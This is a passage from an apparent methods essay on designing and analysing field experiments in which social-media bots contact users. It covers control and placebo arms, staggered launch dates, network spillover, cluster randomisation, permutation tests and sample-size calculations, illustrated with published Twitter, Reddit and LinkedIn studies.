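Askari and colleagues began in September 2022 with US Twitter users who had used at least one of 1,763 keywords about sport, entertainment or lifestyle in a single week. They removed people who had tweeted only once or more than 20 times, accounts with unusually many or few followers, and suspected bots. They then randomly divided the remaining 28,457 users into three groups. One group got replies from bots with male names and photographs, another from bots with female names and photographs, and the control group got no contact.

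The bots ran from 19 January to 3 February 2023. Every eight hours, the software looked for new tweets containing a keyword and replied with a comment written by GPT-2, a link to a news site and a request such as "follow @wsj". No user got more than one reply a day. The 28 bots sent 28,211 replies and received 241 answers, fewer than one per hundred replies.

A week after the bots stopped, Askari and colleagues measured how much each arm had changed. The table gives the intention-to-treat results, relative to the control group.

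| Outcome | Assigned to male bots | Assigned to female bots |
|---|---|---|
| News accounts followed | Increase | No significant change |
| Likes of news posts | No significant change | Increase |
| Retweets of news posts | No significant change | No significant change |
| Posts about politics | No significant change | No significant change |
| Likes of political posts | No significant change | No significant change |

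Two of the ten comparisons passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the bots had no effect on anything, about one comparison in twenty would pass by chance, so two in ten is only modest evidence. Among users who had received a reply, the gains of 0.69 and 0.75 news accounts were right at the threshold (P = 0.05). These gains are about 5 per cent of the 14 news accounts that the average user in the bot arms already followed. The extra likes came mainly from people who already tweeted about politics.

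Askari and colleagues concluded that the female bots worked somewhat better, but this is uncertain. A significant result in one arm and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the arms differ, and the two gains in follows differ by only 0.06 accounts.

The control group also protected the results from a serious fault in the data. Before the bots started, Twitter's data service often returned only part of the list of accounts that a user followed. The lists from before the experiment contained 6.5 million follows, an average of 230 per user, and those from about a month later contained 17.3 million, an average of 607. Without a control group, the study would have wrongly attributed hundreds of new follows per person to the bots.

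Because users were assigned at random, subtracting the control group's change removes this fault on average. But an error of several hundred accounts that varies from user to user can easily hide an effect of less than one account. Askari and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that they therefore based the follow results only on the 11,254 users with full lists from both dates. They also dropped people whose totals had changed implausibly, for example by growing 50 per cent or more.

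Dropping users because of a fault that predated the bots is fairly safe, since the bots could not have caused it. The cut-offs on growth are riskier because they depend on what people did after the bots started. If a bot had persuaded someone to follow hundreds of accounts, the cut-offs would have removed that person from the results. This bias is probably tiny, since the effects were less than one account per person.

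Askari and colleagues could also have used the control group to get a cleaner estimate of the bots' effect on the people they reached. They collected the control group's tweets too, so they could tell which control users would have got a reply. They could have followed each user in every arm from their first keyword tweet onwards. No bot had contacted anyone before that tweet, so the bots could not have influenced who entered the comparison, and the researchers would not have needed to reweight it.

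*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes an experiment in which software monitored Reddit for insults. The first time it detected one from a user, it randomly assigned that user to receive a bot's reply or no reply. Everyone in both groups had therefore posted something the bot could reply to.

### Awards from an apparent human and a declared bot

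Oda and colleagues also waited for users to write something before assigning them. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they searched 12 general-interest Reddit communities, on subjects such as books and personal finance, for recent posts and comments that had attracted little attention and came from fairly inexperienced users. They randomly assigned each post or comment to one of nine conditions.

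In eight conditions, the author received a short message and a badge worth about a dollar. The sender appeared to be either an ordinary person or a bot that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. In the ninth, the researchers only observed. There were 2,442 cases, with 263 to 275 in each condition.

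No award raised activity over the next 12 hours, and winners of the bot's lottery made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) than the control group. The only apparent benefit relative to the control group was that contributions by people whom the human account had praised for moral integrity later received more votes (p = 0.048).

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the award had no effect. With many comparisons, some small p-values will appear by chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests, but reported uncorrected values after seeing mostly null results. Even if we count only the eight comparisons with the control group on number of words, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. The p-value for the bot's lottery is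 above that threshold, and counting the several other outcomes would make the threshold stricter still.

The evidence about contact is stronger. People wrote back significantly more often to the apparent human than to the bot. They also wrote back to the human account less often after a lottery award than after praise for their logic (p = 0.003). The four reasons allow six pairwise comparisons, and multiplying the p-value by six to correct for them gives 0.018, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

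The other conditions give little evidence that people dislike awards from bots. The bot's praise did not reduce activity, and Oda and colleagues report no significant difference in activity between winners of the bot's lottery and winners of the human account's lottery. If the negative effect is real, it may come from the combination of a bot and a random prize, or mostly from the prize.

The researchers selected users who had just posted, often in the middle of a burst of activity. Activity then fell in general, including among people who received nothing. Without this control group, the researchers could easily have concluded that every award discouraged people.

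Reddit also changed how it notified people about awards halfway through the experiment. The researchers assigned cases to all nine conditions throughout, so the change could not make one condition look better because of when it ran, but it may have made all the awards less noticeable. After six months, Reddit also secretly restricted two of the "human" accounts. Randomisation doesn't correct for this, because such a restriction can weaken one treatment without affecting the others.

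The null results may not apply to every kind of award. An earlier Reddit experiment by Burtch and colleagues found that anonymous awards increased activity. That experiment used a sample three times as large, with only two conditions, and took place before Reddit replaced its award system.

### Experiments that compare bots with one another

Some experiments randomise which bot a user meets but have no group without a bot. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created eight accounts that looked like people and differed only in which US party they supported and how strongly. They sorted users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News into blocks with similar politics, activity and follower numbers. Within each block, they randomly assigned which type of account would follow each user.

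Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.1 to 13.5. This implies that users followed back roughly 14 per cent of the time when the account shared their party and 5 per cent when it did not. Democrats and Republicans behaved alike. Twitter blocked the accounts from following more people after two of the planned fourteen days, so the experiment included 842 users instead of 6,000. The smaller sample made the estimate less precise, but the block would not have biased it if it affected all the accounts alike.

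This result doesn't require a no-contact arm, because every follow-back was by definition an AI-induced tie, and the random assignment isolates the effect of shared party. But we can't tell from the experiment whether people who followed a bot ended up with more ties overall or followed somebody else less. Shared party may also matter less for other kinds of contact. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* reports that an existing social connection made people more willing to reply to a correction, while shared partisanship had no significant effect.

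Randomising one trait at a time avoids the confounding that can arise when bots differ in several ways. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2020) also found higher follow-back rates for partisan bots, especially conservative ones, but it lists the popularity of the first account each bot followed as a possible confounder of the bot's follower count.

The largest comparisons of this kind test many traits at once. In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues (2014) ran 120 bots in a factorial design, which includes every combination of traits. The bots were male or female, were more or less active, and either only reposted others' tweets or also generated their own. Each bot targeted 200 random users, 200 software developers, or 200 developers closely connected to each other.

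Activity made the most difference to follower numbers, accounting for 54 per cent of the variation among bots aimed at random users, 73 per cent among those aimed at the unconnected developers and 49 per cent among those aimed at the connected ones. Gender mattered noticeably only in the connected group, where it accounted for 21 per cent. The bots aimed at that group also gained the fewest followers. *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour, 2019) tested 256 bots in a similar way and found that those with a specific interest, such as art or sport, were more successful.

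These results rank strategies for attracting followers. If researchers used the same design to study links between the targets, it could not tell them how many links would have formed without any bot. For two types of bot, the observed difference is

(baseline + effect of active bot) − (baseline + effect of quiet bot),

and the baseline cancels out. Suppose that targets of active bots form 60 links with each other and targets of quiet bots form 50. If the baseline is 45, the bots added 15 and 5 links. If it is 65, they prevented 5 and 15. The active bot comes out ten links ahead either way, and only a no-contact arm can distinguish the two cases.

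The 2014 experiment also shows why bots should be created in random order. Freitas and colleagues created all 60 high-activity bots first, and the last 30 bots all had low activity and machine-written tweets. Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 accounts, most of them from the end of the sequence. They suspect that Twitter noticed so many accounts coming from the same internet addresses, and that poor writing also contributed. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the bots created last also had machine-written tweets.

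The researchers then left the suspended bots out of the comparison of strategies. If Twitter removed the least convincing of the bots that posted machine-written tweets, the remaining ones would make that strategy look more effective than it was. This may partly explain why bots with some machine-written tweets received more replies and retweets than bots that only reposted, a result that surprised the researchers. Keeping every bot in its assigned group, suspended or not, would have avoided this problem.

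### What each arm isolates

A no-contact arm lets researchers measure a bot's total effect, but not identify which part of its behaviour is responsible. Askari and colleagues' bots wrote a friendly comment, linked to a news site and asked people to follow an outlet. Any of these could have caused the extra follows, as could the attention itself. A placebo arm addresses this by assigning users an account that differs from the treatment only in the feature being tested. For the news bots, the placebo account could have made the same kind of comment without the link or the request.

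For a bot that introduces people to each other, five arms would separate the main possibilities:

- no contact
- a silent account that follows the targets but never posts
- an active account that posts and replies to them but makes no introductions
- a human account that makes introductions
- the full bot, which does everything the active account does and also makes introductions

| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
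|---|---|
| Silent account against no contact | Gaining a new follower, and any suggestions the platform makes as a result |
| Active account against silent account | Posts, replies and retweets |
| Full bot against active account | Introductions |
| Full bot against human account | Being a bot, or being seen as one |
| Full bot against no contact | Everything the bot does |

The first three differences add up to the last, so the arms divide the total effect into parts.

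The silent account matters because a new follower can be enough to get a response. In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, a 2020 experiment on Twitter, bots recruited subjects by liking their tweets and following them, and 19.3 per cent followed back on average. The bots later stopped tweeting for the whole fourth phase. A silent phase like this compares people with their own earlier behaviour, so a change in the news could affect the result. A silent arm that runs alongside the others avoids this problem.

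The active account needs to match the full bot closely. If the full bot posts 36 tweets a day, of which ten are introductions, the active account should also post 36, including ten that each address one target without recommending another. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of introductions with the effect of more messages.

In Oda and colleagues' experiment, software ran both the "human" and the bot account, so the comparison isolated the effect of how the account presented itself. An arm in which a real person writes the introductions would test whether people write them better than software does. If that person's account is also labelled as human and the bot's as a bot, the comparison can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of who wrote the introductions.

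*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) separates a bot's presence from its label more fully. Small discussion groups got either no bot or the same bot labeled "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". Comparing the labeled versions with each other isolates the effect of the label, whereas comparing any of them with no bot also includes the effect of the bot's messages. The discussions were arranged for the experiment, but the same conditions would work in ordinary activity on a social network.

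A bot can also assist a real person instead of replacing one. In *Bots and Political Influence*, Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016) asked 12 volunteers to open Twitter accounts and comment on three political broadcasts before the 2015 British election. Half of the accounts also used software that automatically followed and retweeted people. The software had very little effect on the network of conversations, but with six accounts in each group, only a huge effect would have been clear.

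### The 2011 experiment with five arms

To repeat the 2011 experiment properly, the operators would need far more than nine target groups of 300 accounts, all collected by a single rule. They would record links within every group for several weeks, then sort the groups into blocks with similar link rates, as Mosleh and colleagues did with users. Within each block, they would randomly assign whole groups to the five arms, because one introduction can lead to further links between other members.

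In 2011, the groups formed an average of 17.8 links each over 21 days, compared with about 12.8 expected from the rate before the bots arrived. A new experiment might divide this increase of five links as follows. All the figures in the table are invented except the last, which is the actual average for 2011.

| Arm | New links per group in 21 days |
|---|---|
| No contact | 16.0 |
| Silent account | 16.0 |
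| Active account, no introductions | 17.4 |
| Human account with introductions | 17.8 |
| Full bot | 17.8 |

In this example, 3.2 of the five extra links would have formed without any bot, for reasons such as news or a product change. The bot's general activity caused 1.4 and its introductions caused 0.4. A person who made the introductions would have done equally well. The operators could claim that the bots increased linking by 11 per cent, from 16.0 to 17.8, but not that the introductions were the main reason.

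A second random draw, within the groups that get a full bot, could measure the effect of the introductions more directly. Before each potential introduction, the software would choose a pair of users, A and B, then toss a coin to decide whether to recommend B to A. The operators would later compare how often A followed B in the pairs that got an introduction and in the pairs that did not.

Links between random pairs are so rare that this test could detect even a small effect. In the 33 days without bots, the targets formed 181 of the 807,300 possible links within their groups. At that rate, 1,000 random pairs would form about 0.14 links in 21 days. If 1,000 introductions led to even five links, chance would be very unlikely to explain them. If the bot chose pairs who were likely to meet anyway, the pairs held back would also link more often, so the comparison would account for this.

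In the analysis of preceding contacts, Mitter and colleagues found 13 links with a bot in their history during the official bot period, but could not tell how many were coincidences. The held-back pairs would help answer this by providing an estimate of how often people follow the user the bot was about to recommend, even without an introduction. However, this design measures only the direct result of an introduction. The comparison of whole groups would capture follow-backs and links that spread to other members.

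Askari and colleagues warn that experiments like theirs may no longer be possible on X because of changes to its data service after Elon Musk bought the company. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) suggest using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can access data and modify parts of the service without the owner's cooperation. Better access would make it easier to record links on the same schedule in every arm, but would leave open whether researchers may contact people without their consent.

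### Random launch dates

All nine bots started on 22 October 2011. If the operators had only nine groups and wanted every group to get a bot eventually, they could still have separated the bots' effect from the season's by randomising each bot's start date.

One could divide the 54 days of the experiment into three 18-day periods, beginning on 19 September, 7 October and 25 October. Three bots would be randomly assigned to start on 7 October, three on 25 October and three on 12 November, after the count has ended. At the 2011 baseline rate, each set of three groups would form about 33 links per period.

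The table compares two explanations for a 39 per cent rise in linking. In one, something unrelated to the bots increases linking everywhere from 25 October. In the other, each bot increases linking in its own group as soon as it starts. The numbers are the links expected in each of the three successive periods.

| Bots start on | Only the season matters | Only the bots matter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | 33, 33, 46 | 33, 46, 46 |
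| 25 October | 33, 33, 46 | 33, 33, 46 |
| 12 November | 33, 33, 46 | 33, 33, 33 |

If all nine bots had started on 25 October, both explanations would predict 33, 33 and 46 in every set. When the launch dates differ, a seasonal change raises all three sets at the same time, while an effect of the bots appears in each set only after that set's launch. The release of iOS 5 on 12 October, for example, would have affected groups with and without bots on the same day.

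As with any simultaneous control group, the operators would estimate the bots' effect, b in the earlier formula, by dividing the growth in the groups that already had a bot by the growth in the groups still waiting. If only the bots matter, the second period gives

b ≈ (46 / 33) ÷ (33 / 33) ≈ 1.39.

If only the season mattered, the same calculation would give 1 in the second period. The third-period comparison, between the six groups with bots and the three still waiting, would also give 1 because linking rose by 39 per cent in all nine groups.

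Random launch dates also let the operators calculate a p-value without assuming that links arrive independently. There are 1,680 ways to assign nine bots to three launch dates, with three bots on each date. If the bots had no effect, the link counts would have been the same under any of these assignments. The operators can therefore recalculate the estimate for all 1,680 and count how many give a result at least as large as the real one. If 40 do, the p-value is 40 / 1,680, or about 0.024. Clumps of links, such as those formed when a few users discover each other's circles in one evening, stay in the data for every recalculation. Mosleh and colleagues used the same approach with 10,000 random reshuffles. In 2011 there was only one launch date, so this method could not be used.

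The draw has to take place in advance. If operators launch a bot when its group seems lively or when the software is ready, the launch date may be related to how many links the group would have formed anyway. Even with a proper draw, an event in one group can coincide with the bot's launch there, and with nine groups a single coincidence could noticeably change the estimate.

Once a bot has started, it should keep running until the count ends, because links it helped to create can lead to other links after it leaves. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) uses this kind of staggered rollout in a simulation where a message reaches 20, 40 and then 80 per cent of users, and those reached early remain exposed.

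The choice of comparison matters if the bots' effect changes over time. The 2011 link rate fell after the official three weeks, possibly because the bots' effect was wearing off. Suppose each bot raises linking by 39 per cent for 18 days and then has no effect. In the third period, linking would fall back in the groups that started on 7 October just as it rose in those that started on 25 October. Someone who used the earlier groups as the control would count that fall as part of the later bots' effect and estimate an increase of 93 per cent (1.39 × 1.39 ≈ 1.93). Groups still waiting for a bot don't cause this error, so at least some of them should wait until the count is over.

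## Spillover between users and the number of groups needed

Randomly choosing whom a bot contacts gives a fair comparison only if contacting one user doesn't change what another user does. That assumption is usually safe in a test of a website's colour scheme, but it rarely holds for ties, because every tie involves two people and the bot may have contacted only one of them.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bot contacts each user. On average, it will contact both people in a quarter of pairs, neither in another quarter and exactly one in the remaining half. A link between two people in that last half belongs to neither the treatment arm nor the control arm. If the bot contacts only a tenth of users, it reaches both people in 1 per cent of pairs, so an introduction that works only when both have heard from the bot would seem to have almost no effect.

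New ties also lead to other ties, through follow-backs and triadic closure. A bot can therefore change links between two people it never contacted.

### How spillover biases a comparison of users

In a hypothetical community of 100 users, each user makes 10 new follows a month within it. A bot persuades everyone it contacts to make two extra follows, spread evenly over the community, and people return half of those extra follows.

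If the bot contacts 50 users, they make 100 extra follows, and the community makes 50 follow-backs, or 0.5 per user. Contacted users then average 12.5 follows and the others average 10.5, so the bot's apparent effect is 2. But if the bot contacts everyone, users make 200 extra follows and 100 follow-backs. They then average 13 follows instead of 10, so the true effect of running the bot across the community is 3.

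The comparison gives too low an estimate because half of the follow-backs come from the uncontacted users. Trencséni (2023), in *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found the same two errors in simulated networks. Treated users miss part of the boost they would get if everyone were treated, and some of their boost spills over to the controls. Treating more users doesn't help if they are scattered at random. In the example, a bot that contacted 90 of the 100 users would produce averages of 12.9 and 10.9, which still differ by 2.

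Spillover can also make an effect look too large. Suppose that the bot recommends half of the users to everyone. Because people have limited attention, each user still makes 10 follows, but moves one from somebody the bot didn't recommend to somebody it did. The recommended users gain 12 followers each and the others gain 8. The apparent effect is 4 followers per user, although the bot has not increased the total number of follows. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from food delivery. If a new feature leads some customers to order faster, they may take drivers away from the control group, which makes the feature look better than it is.

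| | Follow-backs: new follows per user | Limited attention: new followers per user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot for nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Bot for half of the users | 12.5 with, 10.5 without | 12 with, 8 without |
| Bot for everybody | 13 | 10 |
| Effect according to a comparison of users | 2 | 4 |
| True effect, everybody against nobody | 3 | 0 |

The random assignment worked perfectly in both cases. A larger experiment of the same kind would only give the wrong answer more precisely.

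### Comparing pairs instead of users

One solution is to set the mixed pairs aside. Li and colleagues compare pairs in which both people got the treatment with pairs in which neither did:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ Z(i)Z(j) / p(i,j) − (1 − Z(i))(1 − Z(j)) / q(i,j) ] × Y(i,j).

Here n is the number of users, Z(i) is 1 if user i got the treatment and 0 otherwise, and Y(i,j) is 1 if i formed a link to j. p(i,j) is the probability that i and j both get the treatment, and q(i,j) is the probability that neither does. Dividing by these probabilities makes up for the pairs left out. In the follow-back example, this method gives the correct answer, 3.

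Counting both the links each user made and those they received would also give 3 in that example. But Li and colleagues proved that this shortcut is generally reliable only if every user has an independent 50% chance of treatment. For example, if introductions worked only when the bot had contacted both people, the shortcut would give only a fifth of the full effect in a test that treated a tenth of users.

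Li and colleagues tried their method on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. One tested a recommendation algorithm that favoured content liked by both users and their friends. Comparing pairs gave an increase of 1.012 per cent on one measure of activity, while comparing users gave 0.076 per cent. We would expect a gap in this direction if spillover had diluted the user-level result, but the evidence is weak because the pair estimate was very imprecise.

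Comparing pairs also doesn't help when a link depends on people outside the pair. In the limited-attention example, it would again give the wrong answer of 4. It can also miss triadic closure, which accounted for almost all new links in Einsiedler and colleagues' study of student groups.

### Randomising whole communities

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, describe the ideal comparison as one between two parallel universes, where everyone gets the treatment in one and nobody does in the other. To approximate this, they divide the network into clusters of connected users and randomly assign each cluster as a whole. In the two examples above, comparing a whole community that has the bot with one that doesn't gives 13 against 10 in the first and 10 against 10 in the second. Both results are correct as long as nothing passes between the communities.

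Villages and schools are often separate enough for this to work, but online networks rarely divide cleanly. *Detecting Network Effects* (Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2017) split LinkedIn into 1,000 clusters of similar size, and only 36 per cent of connections fell inside a cluster. With 10,000 clusters of about 4,400 members each, the share was 21 per cent.

Suppose half of those 10,000 clusters get a treatment. All of a treated user's connections inside their own cluster are treated, as are about half of their other connections, so roughly 60 per cent of their connections are treated (0.21 + 0.79/2). Randomising users one by one would give 50 per cent. If the follow-back example had clusters with this many outside connections, the estimate would rise only from 2 to about 2.2.

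Larger clusters contain more of the links between users but leave fewer clusters to randomise. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) found in simulations that clustering could greatly reduce bias without adding too much noise. Clustering helped most when people's contacts tended to know each other and when people influenced each other strongly.

Researchers disagree about whether clusters should be equal in size. Saveski and colleagues required equal sizes because a few large clusters can dominate a result. At Facebook, Karrer and colleagues found that unequal clusters often captured spillover better and, after a statistical adjustment for differences between clusters, gave results at least as precise as those from equal clusters.

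LinkedIn has also used a design that takes less effort, which lets it run dozens of these experiments a year. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019), each cluster consists of one person and that person's direct connections. The design measures how a person is affected when their connections are treated, but not effects that travel further through the network.

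Operators who assign whole target groups to arms should choose groups from parts of the network with few links between them. They should also record whether anyone in a group without a bot follows or hears from another group's bot, since such contact would make the groups more alike.

### Counting treated contacts

If some spillover remains, researchers can try to measure it with an exposure model, a rule that sorts users by their own treatment and that of their contacts. Ugander and colleagues consider several ways to decide whether a treated user's experience is close enough to what it would be if everyone were treated. The rule might require that all of the user's contacts be treated, or at least k of them, or at least a fraction q.

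Strict rules leave very few users to analyze. If a user has ten contacts and each person is assigned by a separate coin toss, the chance that all eleven are treated is 1 in 2,048. If the eleven belong to three clusters and each cluster is assigned by one coin toss, the chance is 1 in 8.

Looser rules can introduce confounding, because people with many contacts are more likely to have a treated one. A simple comparison of users with and without treated contacts would partly compare popular people with unpopular ones. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) corrects for this by weighting each person by one divided by the chance of their exposure. Researchers can calculate these chances exactly, or simulate them, because they designed the random draw.

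Aronow and Samii applied the method to an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. The researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 schools to host the programme, then randomly chose half of the eligible students in those schools to take part. At the end of the year, they asked students whether they had worn a wristband supporting the programme, and almost no eligible students in the 28 schools without the programme had.

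| Student's exposure | Increase in wearing a wristband, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took part and had a friend who took part | 30 | 26 to 34 |
| Did not take part but had a friend who did | 15 | 10 to 21 |
| Attended a host school, but neither the student nor any friend took part | 6 | −7 to 18 |

Comparing participants only with their non-participating friends would have given an effect of about 15 points, half the real one. The comparison with schools that did not have the programme showed the full effect.

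The researchers asked students about their friends at the start of the year. Timing matters even more for a bot that creates ties, because if users are sorted by the contacts they have after the bot has run, the categories will depend on the outcome. Researchers should use a record of the network from before the launch.

Every exposure model also assumes a limit to how far spillover travels. Eckles and colleagues doubt that it stops at direct contacts, because if people respond to their friends' behaviour, those friends respond to their own friends too. In their simulations, analysing only people with suitably treated neighbours reduced the bias further, but often lost so much precision that a simple comparison was more accurate overall.

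### Varying the share of users contacted

Researchers can learn about spillover without a map of the network if they vary the share of users the bot contacts in each community. They first randomly assign each community a share, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which of its users the bot contacts. Aronow and Samii trace this two-stage approach to work by Hudgens and Halloran in 2008.

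The uncontacted users now provide a measure of spillover. In the follow-back example, they make 10.5 follows in communities where the bot contacts half of the users and 10 where it contacts nobody, so the spillover is 0.5. In the limited-attention example, the figures are 8 and 10, which shows that the bot takes followers away from the people it doesn't recommend. The full effect is the difference between communities where the bot contacts everyone and those where it contacts nobody.

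Testing intermediate shares is useful because spillover may not grow in proportion to the share of users a bot reaches. If people act only after hearing from several contacts, a bot that reaches one user in ten may appear to cause no spillover, while one that reaches half the community sets off many new links. However, each extra share needs its own set of communities, so testing several shares soon requires many communities.

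### Running both kinds of experiment at once

Researchers can check whether clustering was necessary by randomising some users individually and others by cluster. If there is no spillover, the two methods should give the same estimate, apart from chance. Saveski and colleagues did this in two LinkedIn experiments that changed how posts were ranked in users' feeds. They counted how often people actively engaged with their feed and rescaled the results to keep the company's figures confidential.

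| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of LinkedIn users | 20% | 36% |
| Length | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Effect, randomised by user | 0.056 | 0.211 |
| Effect, randomised by cluster | 0.077 | 0.539 |
| P-value for the difference | 0.42 | 0.048 |

Spillover probably explains at least some of the gap in the second experiment, since a person who engages more gives their connections more to see. But the result was only just significant at the 5 per cent level, and only after Saveski and colleagues subtracted each user's earlier activity to reduce noise. Without that step, the p-value was 0.26.

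Facebook's system runs the two designs side by side by default, and Karrer and colleagues report two experiments in which spillover was substantial. An operator of nine bots could hardly do the same. LinkedIn got one borderline result from hundreds of millions of users, so comparing the two designs across a few dozen target groups would probably be inconclusive. A small experiment should therefore randomise whole groups from the start.

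### When several bots reach the same user

So far we have assumed that each user has either met a bot or not, but some operators run many bots that work together. In late 2014, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues used 39 bots to spread eight new hashtags among Twitter users in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, 2017). One hashtag encouraged people to get a flu vaccination and another to high-five a stranger. The bots had about 25,000 followers in total. Whenever a user followed one bot, the others tried to get that user to follow them too, so many people followed several.

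The bots also retweeted each other, so a user who followed only one could see messages from several. This would have made it hard to keep an untreated control group for any one bot. It makes more sense to treat the 39 bots as one intervention and measure how much of it reached each person.

Mønsted and colleagues compared two explanations of why people retweeted the hashtags. In simple contagion, every message has the same independent chance of working. If a user sees each message with probability q and retweets after seeing it with probability ρ, the chance of a retweet after N messages is

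1 − (1 − ρq)^N.

In complex contagion, the chance that a user retweets depends on how many different accounts they have heard from, and it rises steeply around some threshold. The complex model fitted the data better for every value of q tested.

This is good evidence that people who heard from more bots behaved differently, but weaker evidence that the additional bots caused the difference. The bots were directed at users partly based on who had already followed a bot back, and users chose how many bots to follow. Someone who follows six unknown accounts may be more willing to retweet in general. Using new hashtags made it unlikely that users had already seen the hashtags elsewhere, but it did not remove this difference between users.

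Random assignment could distinguish between the explanations. One arm would get six messages from a single bot, and another would get two from each of three bots. If people see a fifth of messages, 74 per cent of users in either arm would see at least one. About 30 per cent in the three-bot arm would see messages from two or more bots, while nobody in the single-bot arm could. Simple contagion predicts the same number of retweets in both arms, and complex contagion predicts a difference. The bots must not retweet each other, because that would blur the distinction between the arms.

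### Pairs that share a person

Even without spillover, ties make precision hard to judge. A group of 300 users has 89,700 possible follow links, but these are not independent observations because they all involve the same 300 people. Each possible link shares at least one person with 1,193 others. If one user goes on holiday, hundreds of possible links become less likely at once.

The variance of the total number of links is therefore

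Σ Var(Y(i,j)) + Σ Cov(Y(i,j), Y(k,l)),

where the second sum covers all combinations of different pairs. Standard methods for independent data leave it out. Dyadic-robust methods, a family developed for data on pairs, include the combinations that share a person. These covariances are often positive, because sociable people make and attract many links, so leaving them out usually makes a result seem too certain.

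Very popular accounts can make the problem extreme. Li and colleagues describe a network in which every link involves one central person. If a coin toss decides each user's treatment, the result depends mainly on that person's toss, no matter how many others join. In their WeChat data, the p-value for one measure rose from 0.024 to 0.245 when they used a more cautious variance estimate that allowed more fully for highly connected users. Under that estimate, the experiment would have needed about three times as many users to pass the usual significance threshold.

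If operators assign whole groups to arms, they can avoid most of this difficulty by reducing each group to one number, its count of new links. Links within a group can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the groups are separate and there are enough of them.

### Permutation tests

The reshuffling described for random launch dates is a permutation test. When operators assign whole groups to arms, they reshuffle which groups got a bot instead of the launch dates.

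Suppose three groups with bots form 19, 17 and 16 links, and three without form 14, 12 and 11. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six groups get a bot. Only two of them give a difference this large in either direction: the actual choice and the one that gives bots to the other three groups. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With three groups in each arm, it can't be lower than that, however strong the effect. With four groups in each arm, there are 70 possible choices, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.029.

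The reshuffling must use the same units as the original random assignment, whether groups or individual users. If operators assigned users one by one, they must reshuffle users and then work out again which pairs are treated, so that all of a user's pairs change together. Reshuffling the pairs separately would wrongly treat them as independent.

A small p-value from this test is evidence that the treatment affected somebody, but not that it added links. In a large enough version of the limited-attention example, reshuffling users would correctly give a tiny p-value even though the total number of links had not changed.

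Researchers can also test for spillover alone. They select some focal users, keep those users' treatments fixed and reshuffle everyone else's. If the focal users' outcomes follow their contacts' real treatments more closely than the reshuffled ones, spillover is the likely reason. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (2015) is a standard reference for such tests. As Saveski and colleagues point out, these tests don't require a special experiment, but the results can depend on the choice of focal users and spillover measure.

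### How many groups an experiment needs

Before the bots arrived in 2011, each target group of 300 formed about 0.61 links a day, which comes to 12.8 in 21 days. Let m₀ be the expected number of links per group without a bot and m₁ the number with one. If the variance of the counts equals their mean, the number of groups needed in each arm is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (m₀ + m₁) / (m₁ − m₀)².

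The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

For a 40 per cent rise, m₁ is 17.9 and the formula gives 9.2 groups. This is slightly too few, because researchers in a small experiment also have to estimate the variance from their data. Allowing for that raises the number to about 11. For an 11 per cent rise, m₁ is 14.2 and the number is about 107.

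These numbers grow in proportion to the ratio of the variance to the mean. The table also shows them for a ratio of 3, the value used earlier to illustrate links that arrive in batches.

| Rise in links | Groups per arm, ratio of 1 | Users in two arms | Groups per arm, ratio of 3 | Users in two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 11 | 6,600 | about 30 | about 18,000 |
| 11 per cent | 107 | 64,200 | about 320 | about 192,000 |

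If the 2011 operators had left four of their nine groups without a bot, the smallest rise they would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting would have been around 70 per cent, even with a ratio of 1. A control group would have made their comparison fair, but the comparison would still have been too small to reliably detect the effect they reported.

A ratio of 3 is quite plausible, because groups differ in how readily their members connect. If c is the standard deviation of the groups' usual rates of forming links divided by the average rate, the ratio is about 1 + c² × m₀. When c is 0.4, the ratio is 3.0 before allowing for links that form in batches.

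Operators can remove some of this variation by subtracting each group's pre-launch link count, scaled to the same number of days. With a 33-day baseline, this would reduce the ratio from 3.0 to about 1.6. But if all the groups had the same usual rate, subtraction would raise the ratio from 1 to 1.6, because the earlier counts also contain chance variation. A regression can estimate how much of the earlier difference to remove, so it is safer when baseline counts are low.

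Running the experiment longer also helps, up to a point. If the ratio is 1, doubling the number of days halves the number of groups needed. But if most of the variation comes from lasting differences between groups, more days will barely help, and operators would need more groups or groups that are more alike.

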